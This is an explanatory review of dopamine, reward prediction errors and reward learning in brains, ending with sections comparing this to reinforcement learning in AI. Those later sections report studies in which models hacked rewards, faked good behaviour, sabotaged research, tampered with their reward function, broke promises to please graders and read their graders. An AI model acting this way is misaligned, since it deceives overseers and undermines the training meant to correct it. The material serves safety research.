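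This may be normal behaviour that animal experiments had not tested, or it may come from an unknown type of dopamine neuron. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* suggests instead that the counterfactual part comes from a partner system that nearly mirrors the reward signal and helps to predict unpleasant events. Parkinson's disease could also have changed the signal, since these patients had lost many of their dopamine neurons. The measurement is indirect. The researchers could not calibrate the electrode in the brain, so they estimated dopamine with a statistical model trained on similar electrodes in solutions of known concentration.

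Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, avoided the effects of Parkinson's disease on dopamine by studying three patients with essential tremor, which is not thought to affect dopamine. Across all trials, dopamine did not distinguish positive from negative RPEs. On trials with possible wins, it distinguished them within 300 milliseconds. On trials with possible losses, dopamine matched a model that learns about punishment separately from reward. It was lower when a punishment was worse than expected, but only 400 to 600 milliseconds after the outcome. The model with separate reward and punishment learning also fitted the choices of 42 healthy people better than an ordinary TD model did. However, the dopamine result comes from three people, and the analysis pooled all their prediction errors,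 so it provides little information about how much people vary.

In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) used a new method that requires no surgery to measure fast changes in dopamine in healthy people, in the nasal tissue that detects smells. As people learned to expect a drink or money, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue. It adjusted quickly when the size or timing of the money changed. This is the pattern expected of a TD error, but the tissue lies outside the brain, so similar measurements in the striatum are still needed.

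Other researchers have changed activity in the human accumbens rather than recording it. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (2025) reports that ultrasound aimed at this region altered how people responded to good outcomes. Electrical stimulation in three patients made them less likely to choose the better option. The region therefore contributes to reward learning, though neither method acts on dopamine alone.

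### An equation for happiness

A surprising win feels better than an expected one, which suggests that prediction errors might also affect mood. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to choose between certain amounts of money and gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The best model of their ratings was

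Happinessₜ = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum covers every trial j up to the present trial t, and:

- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness;
- CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it;
- EV is the expected value, or average outcome, of the gamble, if the person chose that instead;
- RPE is the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value;
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each of these affects happiness;
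- γ, here a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less.

Suppose w₂ is 4 points of happiness per pound and w₃ is 7. A person chooses a gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal probability, so its expected value is £1. If the gamble pays £2, the RPE is +1 and happiness rises by 4 × 1 + 7 × 1 = 11 points. If it pays nothing, the RPE is −1 and happiness falls by 3 points, since 4 × 1 + 7 × (−1) = −3.

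| Gamble | Outcome | EV | RPE | Change in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | Win £2 | 1 | 1 | +11 |
| Win £2 or nothing | Nothing | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | Nothing | −1 | 1 | +3 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | Lose £2 | −1 | −1 | −11 |

So getting nothing disappoints people in one gamble and relieves them in the other. Since RPE is the reward minus the expected value, the two gamble terms add up to 7 × reward − 3 × expected value. High expectations make people happier while they wait but less happy overall for any given outcome.

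With the average forgetting factor of 0.61, a win five trials ago has 8 per cent of the effect of a win just now. This helps explain why people's happiness did not rise as their winnings grew. They earned an average of £28.51, but their happiness ratings went from 60 to 54 out of 100, which was not a significant change.

On average, the model explained 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings. The researchers then put a short version of the task in a phone app, and 18,420 people gave more than 200,000 ratings. When they divided these people into 92 groups, guaranteed rewards, expected values and RPEs all raised happiness in every group. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021) describes a preregistered replication. It mostly confirmed the original results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's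 catalogue of replications.

The connection with dopamine is less certain. Activity in the ventral striatum during the task predicted later happiness and responded to the quantities in the equation, but a test of whether this activity mediated the effect of events on happiness was not significant. While people were rating their happiness, their ratings were related to activity in the insula and not in the striatum. *A link between age, affect, and predictions* cites a later experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine increased the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This evidence is more direct, though it does not show that a dopamine burst is itself a pleasant feeling.

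Blain and Rutledge (2020) challenged the equation in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. In their task, people had to learn each option's chance of winning, and the size of the prize was unrelated to that chance. If an option wins 80 per cent of the time, the error about probability after a win is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The RPE is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for a prize of 10 points but 0.2 × 80 = 16 for a prize of 80. Happiness followed the error about probability and not the RPE. People may therefore react most to surprises that teach them something useful, though this cannot be the whole explanation, because happiness followed RPEs in the 2014 task even though the odds were known and there was nothing to learn.

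Happiness also depends on other people's outcomes. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* that unequal outcomes lowered happiness on average, whether a person got more or less than a partner. An equation based only on a person's own rewards cannot explain this.

### Schizophrenia

Schizophrenia can cause delusions, hallucinations and a loss of motivation. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that psychosis begins when the dopamine system makes unimportant things seem important. The person feels that a stranger's glance or a car's number plate matters, and develops a delusion to explain why. Antipsychotic drugs weaken this feeling of importance, but the person still has to unlearn the delusion.

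A related theory, which Dudhabhate and Costa describe as heavily debated, is that false prediction errors create false associations. Suppose a passing car has no value, but a random dopamine burst of 0.5 accompanies one car in five. On average, each car comes with a false error of 0.1. The car's learned value rises to 0.1, where the ordinary error of −0.1, from expecting something that never comes, cancels the false error. The value stays at 0.1 for as long as the bursts continue.

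The strongest evidence for a dopamine abnormality in schizophrenia comes from positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure how much dopamine the brain can make. In 2012 Oliver Howes and colleagues pooled such studies and found a large average increase in the striatum of people with schizophrenia (0.79 standard deviations, in an analysis that also included measures of dopamine release). Dopamine receptors differed much less. But PET averages over many minutes, so it cannot show whether the extra dopamine arrives in bursts at the wrong moments. The increase is also greatest in the dorsal striatum, whereas most researchers studying reward prediction errors examine the ventral striatum. Dopamine production often appears normal in patients whom standard antipsychotics do not help.

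Brain scans usually show weaker responses to rewards in patients' ventral striatum, but the responses should be stronger if extra dopamine simply enlarged every prediction error. In 2008 Graham Murray and colleagues reported that, compared with healthy people, people with psychosis had weaker midbrain responses to reward prediction errors but stronger responses to neutral events. Tiago Maia and Frank proposed in 2017 that dopamine neurons fire too many random bursts and too few bursts in response to events that matter. The random bursts would cause delusions, and the missing ones would reduce motivation. This theory can explain both the PET and fMRI results, but nobody has recorded such bursts in patients.

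Behavioural evidence for misplaced salience is mixed. In 2009 Jonathan Roiser and colleagues tested whether people responded faster to picture features irrelevant to reward. Overall, patients did not do this more than healthy people, but patients with delusions did it more than those without.

Medication makes all these comparisons harder, because most patients take drugs that block dopamine receptors. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia* (2013) discusses drug studies in healthy people. In one of these, Pessiglione and colleagues found that haloperidol weakened reward signals. A weak signal in a patient may therefore be an effect of treatment. Studies of people who have not yet taken antipsychotics avoid this problem but are usually small.

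### Depression

Many people with depression lose interest or pleasure in things they used to enjoy, a symptom called anhedonia. One explanation is that their dopamine system responds too weakly to rewards. Animal research makes this plausible. In mice, a stress-related chemical normally increases dopamine release in the accumbens, but in 2012 Julia Lemos and colleagues found that severe stress stopped it from doing so.

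Some human studies fit this explanation. Poornima Kumar and colleagues reported in 2008 that prediction error signals were weaker in people with depression who had not recovered on medication, and Victoria Gradin and colleagues found a similar reduction in the striatum and midbrain in 2011. But in 2017 Rutledge's group scanned 32 people with depression and 20 without as they gambled, and found normal error signals in the ventral striatum of those with depression. Prediction errors also had their usual effect on happiness, in the scanner and among 1,833 phone users.

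The results may differ because the earlier studies required people to learn, whereas the gambling task stated the odds. Striatal error signals can be absent in people who fail to learn, so poor learning may cause a weak signal rather than result from it. The studies also differed in how severe the depression was and whether people took antidepressants.

Rutledge's group found that people with more severe depressive symptoms had a lower baseline, w₀, in the happiness equation. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) also uses this baseline term to study depression. If the baseline is the main difference, a win lifts a depressed person's mood by the normal amount but from a lower starting point. This may not apply to everyone with anhedonia, and people may enjoy a small win in a game without regaining interest in their lives.

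In 2013, Quentin Huys and colleagues analysed 392 sessions of a reward task and found that depression and anhedonia were linked mainly to reduced sensitivity to reward rather than slower learning. The two can look alike at first. For example, one person might have a learning rate of 0.3 but experience a reward of 1 as only 0.5, while another values the reward fully but has a learning rate of 0.1. If both start out expecting nothing and are rewarded every time, their expectations after five rewards are almost the same, at about 0.42 and 0.41. With more rewards, the first person's expectation levels off near 0.5, while the second's approaches 1.

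| Person | Learned value after 5 rewards | Learned value after 50 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to reward | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Slower learner | 0.41 | 0.99 |

Researchers could therefore mistake one problem for the other in a short experiment. The distinction matters for the RPE account because a person who values rewards less will have smaller prediction errors even if their dopamine neurons calculate them correctly.

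Drugs that act on dopamine can help some patients with depression. In a 2025 trial by Michael Browning and colleagues, 150 people whose depression had resisted other treatment took either pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors, or a placebo, alongside their usual antidepressant. Symptoms improved more with pramipexole over 12 weeks. The trial does not show whether the drug worked by changing prediction errors, motivation or something else. Pramipexole's side effects include compulsive behaviour.

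### Impulse control disorders

Pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, is one of the Parkinson's drugs that can cause compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also seek sex compulsively, often with no history of such problems.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 Parkinson's patients and found that 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder at the time, compared with 7 per cent of those not taking an agonist. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues reported on 411 patients followed for several years. Over five years, about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. The problems usually faded after patients stopped the drug. Neither study assigned treatments at random, but people who take agonists for restless legs syndrome can develop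 the same problems, so Parkinson's disease is not the only cause.

One explanation is that agonists hide omission dips. The drug continues to stimulate D2 receptors when a patient loses a bet, even though the patient's own dopamine falls. Suppose a bet wins £2 a quarter of the time and otherwise loses £1. It loses 25 pence on average, and an ordinary learner eventually values it at −0.25. If losses have only a quarter of their normal effect on learning, the value V stops changing when

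0.25 × (2 − V) = 0.75 × ¼ × (V + 1)

which gives a V of about 0.71. The losing bet now seems worth taking, and more experience will not correct the mistake.

*Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* (2018) supports part of this account, reporting that dopamine drugs can improve learning from good outcomes and impair learning from bad ones. But most patients who take agonists do not become compulsive gamblers, so hidden dopamine dips alone cannot explain who does. In 2010 Valerie Voon and colleagues compared patients with and without compulsive behaviour. In those with it, agonists sped up learning from wins and increased the striatal signal for better-than-expected outcomes. This suggests that compulsive behaviour may come from overreacting to gains as much as from failing to register losses.

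Another explanation, from the theory of incentive salience, is that the drugs make cues for reward more attractive. In 2011 Sean O'Sullivan and colleagues used PET to scan Parkinson's patients after a dose of levodopa as they looked at pictures of food, money, sex and gambling. Patients with compulsive behaviour released more dopamine in the ventral striatum than patients without it. Andrew Evans and colleagues had earlier studied patients who took too much of their medication, and found that dopamine release correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. But both studies were small, and the patients were already behaving compulsively, so months of that behaviour could have caused the stronger response.

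Parkinson's disease itself may make these effects more likely. It usually damages dopamine inputs to the dorsal striatum before those to the ventral striatum, so a dose that restores movement may overstimulate the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. This possibility is compatible with both explanations.

An experiment could distinguish these two explanations. Patients would learn about several bets before starting an agonist, then choose between them on the drug without seeing any results. If the drug works only by masking dips in dopamine, their choices should not change until they have new losses to learn from. If it increases wanting, the bets with the most tempting prizes should become more attractive immediately.

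## How reward signals shape what a learner comes to want

A drug that stimulates dopamine receptors can give a Parkinson's patient an urge to gamble, so changing a reward signal can change what a person wants. Explanations of how this happens often run four things together:

- the event that counts as reward, such as sugar reaching the tongue or the gut;
- the error that teaches, such as the dopamine burst when a bun is sweeter than expected;
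- the value that the learner stores, such as the appeal of the bakery that sold the bun;
- the goal that the learner pursues, such as reaching the bakery before it closes.

Reward, prediction error, cue value and goal usually occur together, but experiments can separate them. A fully expected drop of juice is a reward that causes no error. A pulse of light to dopamine neurons can act as an error without any reward. Pigeons peck a lit key even when pecking loses them grain, so the value of a cue can work against the bird's goal. Rats short of sodium approached a lever that had only ever brought them disgusting salt water, so an animal can pursue something it has never found rewarding. People who talk about "seeking dopamine" are confusing the error with the goal.

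### Where primary reward comes from

Primary rewards are events that an animal finds rewarding without having to learn to. The TD equation includes reward as a number, r, but does not specify how that number is set. In the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem probably determine much of the value of primary rewards. They monitor the body's water, salt, energy and temperature and can influence dopamine neurons.

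Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out the general form of the theory behind the salt-hunger model, in which reward is movement towards bodily balance. An animal's drive is its overall distance from the ideal level of every need:

drive = (sum of |ideal level − actual level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

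The numbers n and m set how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from balance. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and a piece of food reduces hunger by 1:

| Hunger | Thirst | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The same food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one that is also thirsty. Experiments have found both effects.

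Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward, the reduction in its drive, also stays as close to balance as it can, provided that it discounts the future. Suppose an animal has a drive of 4. It can go straight to 0 and earn 4, or let its drive climb to 9 first, earning −5 and then 9. Without discounting, both routes total 4, so the animal has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth only −5 + 8.1 = 3.1. The theory therefore gives a reason for discounting, which is an assumption in TD learning.

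Food takes minutes to change the body, but dopamine neurons respond to juice almost at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste as an early estimate of how food will affect the body. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. It also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered directly to the stomach, although both satisfied their thirst.

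An estimate of reward is useful only if something corrects it when it is wrong. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues found a dopamine pathway in mice that could do this. Licking one flavoured drink triggered an infusion of sugar into the mouse's stomach, and licking another triggered an infusion of water. After six days, the mice's preference for the sugar-paired flavour had risen from 35 to 81 per cent. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during training, the preference barely changed (from 48 to 53 per cent). Mice with these neurons silenced still learned to avoid a flavour that came before illness.

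When mice received a liquid meal directly into the stomach, dopamine rose after about 48 seconds in part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict, and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. Most researchers would not have looked there. Dopamine did not rise in the accumbens core or the dorsolateral striatum. The response was more than three times as large on the left side of the brain as on the right, and recordings from both sides of the same mice confirmed the difference. Brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake showed dopamine release in the matching area on the left. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) covers the work and quotes Zachary Knight, one of the researchers, as saying that the field had not understood how this learning works in the brain.

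Grove and colleagues then replaced the sugar with stimulation of dopamine axons in the front part of this region, 20 seconds after the mice drank a calorie-free flavoured liquid. The mice came to prefer the flavour, so mice can learn to want a flavour through dopamine in this pathway. However, they would not work for the stimulation itself, and it did not make them eat more.

Other research suggests that the gut influences motivation more directly. In *Separate gut-brain circuits for fat and sugar reinforcement combine to promote overeating*, McDougle, de Araujo and colleagues (2024) report that fat and sugar release dopamine through separate fibres of the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, and that the two nutrients together release more dopamine than the sum of what each releases alone. *Rethinking Appetite* describes animals that learned to stimulate a gut pathway in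 this nerve. Stimulating the nerve may activate dopamine neurons with many targets, whereas Grove's group stimulated axons in one small area, so the results need not conflict. But the groups still disagree about whether nutrients in the gut normally release much dopamine in the striatum.

### Do animals come to want the signal itself?

Electrical self-stimulation provides the best evidence that reward signals shape what a learner comes to want. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief current. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, and rats in later experiments pressed thousands of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a limited period each day to press for either food or stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus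 chose stimulation over food and starved.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave a few patients similar buttons for stimulating their own brains. One man pressed his up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Another patient pressed most often for a site that frustrated him, because he felt he was about to recover a memory that never came. His behavior fits Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking. But Heath's reports are weak evidence because they describe a handful of severely ill people without proper controls. Some of the work was also abusive, including an attempt to change the first man's sexual orientation.

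These experiments show that a learner can come to seek whatever delivers strong stimulation once it has received some, but not that ordinary rewards teach an animal to pursue its own reward signal. The rat learns to value the lever in the usual way, because a large prediction error follows each press. A learner whose goal was the signal itself would seek stimulation as soon as it understood what an electrode could do, even if it had never felt the current.

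Unlike rats, people can take this test. Many people know that drugs and electrodes can activate the brain's reward system, and most pursue neither. Fear of surgery, addiction and the law explains some of this, so their restraint is only moderate evidence. One exception is a man whom Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described in 2012. He had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he asked for more current so that he would feel happier.

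Better evidence comes from animals whose learned values lead them to lose reward. A pigeon attracted to a lit key will peck it even when pecking cancels the grain and the dopamine that the grain would have released, so pecking is a poor way to maximise either. Action prediction errors separate learning from reward even further, because they strengthen whatever action an animal often takes, whether or not a reward follows. A rat that stops pressing for food that has made it ill does not show whether it wanted the food or the dopamine signal, because a rat seeking the signal would also stop once the food no longer produced it.

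### Is reward the goal of an artificial learner?

Programmers who use reinforcement learning give an artificial system a number that depends on what it does. Many people assume that a well-trained system will then try to get the highest number it can. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. In the simplest method of the kind he had in mind,

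change in connections = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Reward sets the size of the change, but the system does not have to perceive it or represent it.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish when the reward comes, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and put it away. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin, so a robot whose goal is to clear rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

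Turner responds to the common argument that training selects for systems that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make this their main goal. Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Real learners do not, just as most people never try cocaine.

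Turner accepts that some people care somewhat about reward. He thinks most would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. In 2023 he also limited the argument to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly.

That limit matters because a system that plans can choose actions by the reward it predicts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Suppose the robot predicts the reward from each plan and picks the highest. If it expects a reward of 1 per minute from clearing rubbish and 60 per minute from holding down the button, it will choose the button. Its choice depends on whether its model predicts reward correctly in a situation it has never experienced.

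Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce reward-focused thoughts that reinforcement learning could then strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of the brain that places reward and learned goals in separate systems. An innate steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, computes reward and triggers reactions such as hunger and fear. A learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with little knowledge. When a person considers a plan, the learning system predicts how the steering system will react, and the person tends to choose plans with a favorable predicted reaction.

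On this view, a person wants stimulation only if the thought of it has gained value. This could happen to someone who notices that many pleasant events produce a similar feeling and comes to value the feeling itself. Byrnes expects this desire to be one among many in most people. The model fits the mixed human evidence, but it does not yet predict who will develop a strong desire for stimulation.

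### Models that learn to exploit their reward

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic calls it specification gaming when a model satisfies the letter of its training but not the spirit. Reward hacking does not by itself show that a model pursues reward, since it may only have learned a habit of writing code to suit the tests.

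But a habit of hacking can spread to other behaviour. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model hints about how to hack, then trained it on real coding tasks. When it learned to hack, it also began to fake good behaviour, sabotage research and consider malicious goals. When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the other bad behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced part of the effect at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The effect of the framing supports Turner's account, because similar hacks led to different motives depending on how the model understood them.

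In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader (the program that scores its answers) by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

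| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. In a separate test on coding style, training another model to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the researchers mostly tested coding tasks, so the figures do not describe released models in general. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped produce the behaviour.

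Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could hack. In simulations, the trained model took severely harmful actions to get a good score, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also carried out unauthorised attacks, which the model never did before this training. But the trained model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it pursued reward beyond the current task.

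These results are evidence against a confident prediction that trained systems will not make reward a main goal. They are compatible with the mechanism Turner proposed, since thoughts about the grader came before high scores and training could strengthen them. The models also seem to have pursued something closer to a grader's approval than to the number that changes their connections. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably try to please the grader as an end in itself.

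### Reward-like units inside language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found units whose activity resembles value and TD error. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model would finish it correctly. If a new paragraph raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. Fewer than 1 per cent of the units in a layer were enough to predict value. Another small group, which they named "dopamine neurons", tracked the errors.

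Switching off the top 1 per cent of value units in a single layer lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent. Switching off the same number of random units had almost no effect. In one layer, the researchers also tested recall of facts, which changed little. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activity.

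The comparison with dopamine is loose. Xu and colleagues found the units by training a separate program to predict errors from the model's activity, and the units do not change any connections while the model writes. They carry information about whether an answer is going well, which a model could use without wanting a reward.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

*Two notions of a goal* points out that people learn and act at the same time, whereas an agent with a training cut-off afterwards only acts on what it has learned. Most language models have such a cut-off, after which their connections stop changing. Brains keep learning throughout life, so a rat strengthens its habit each time it presses a stimulation lever. A model that tampered with its reward after training would get no such reinforcement. It could still adapt through changes in its activity, as in meta-reinforcement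 learning, but earlier training would have shaped how it did so.

Training a language model usually combines everything the designers care about into one score, which is used to adjust connections throughout the network, whereas dopamine carries different signals to different parts of the brain. These include errors about actions in the tail of the striatum and information about nutrients in the amygdala. There may therefore be no single quantity in the brain that a person could try to maximise.

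An animal's brain computes its reward using rules that evolution largely set. Saccharin and drugs can trigger this reward misleadingly, but the animal cannot inspect the rules. A language model's reward usually comes from a separate program, which engineers can rewrite at any time and which the model can sometimes access. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 looked for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples.

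The value of a reward depends on bodily need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, food loses value as an animal eats and becomes unpleasant once the body passes its ideal level, which limits how much food the animal seeks. By contrast, an AI model normally gets the same score for a correct answer however many it has already given. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that changing rewards in a similar way could help prevent artificial systems from pursuing one objective without limit. This protection would work only if the system could not bypass it. The rats that starved in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment had normal hunger, but electrical brain stimulation gave them a reward that did not depend on eating.
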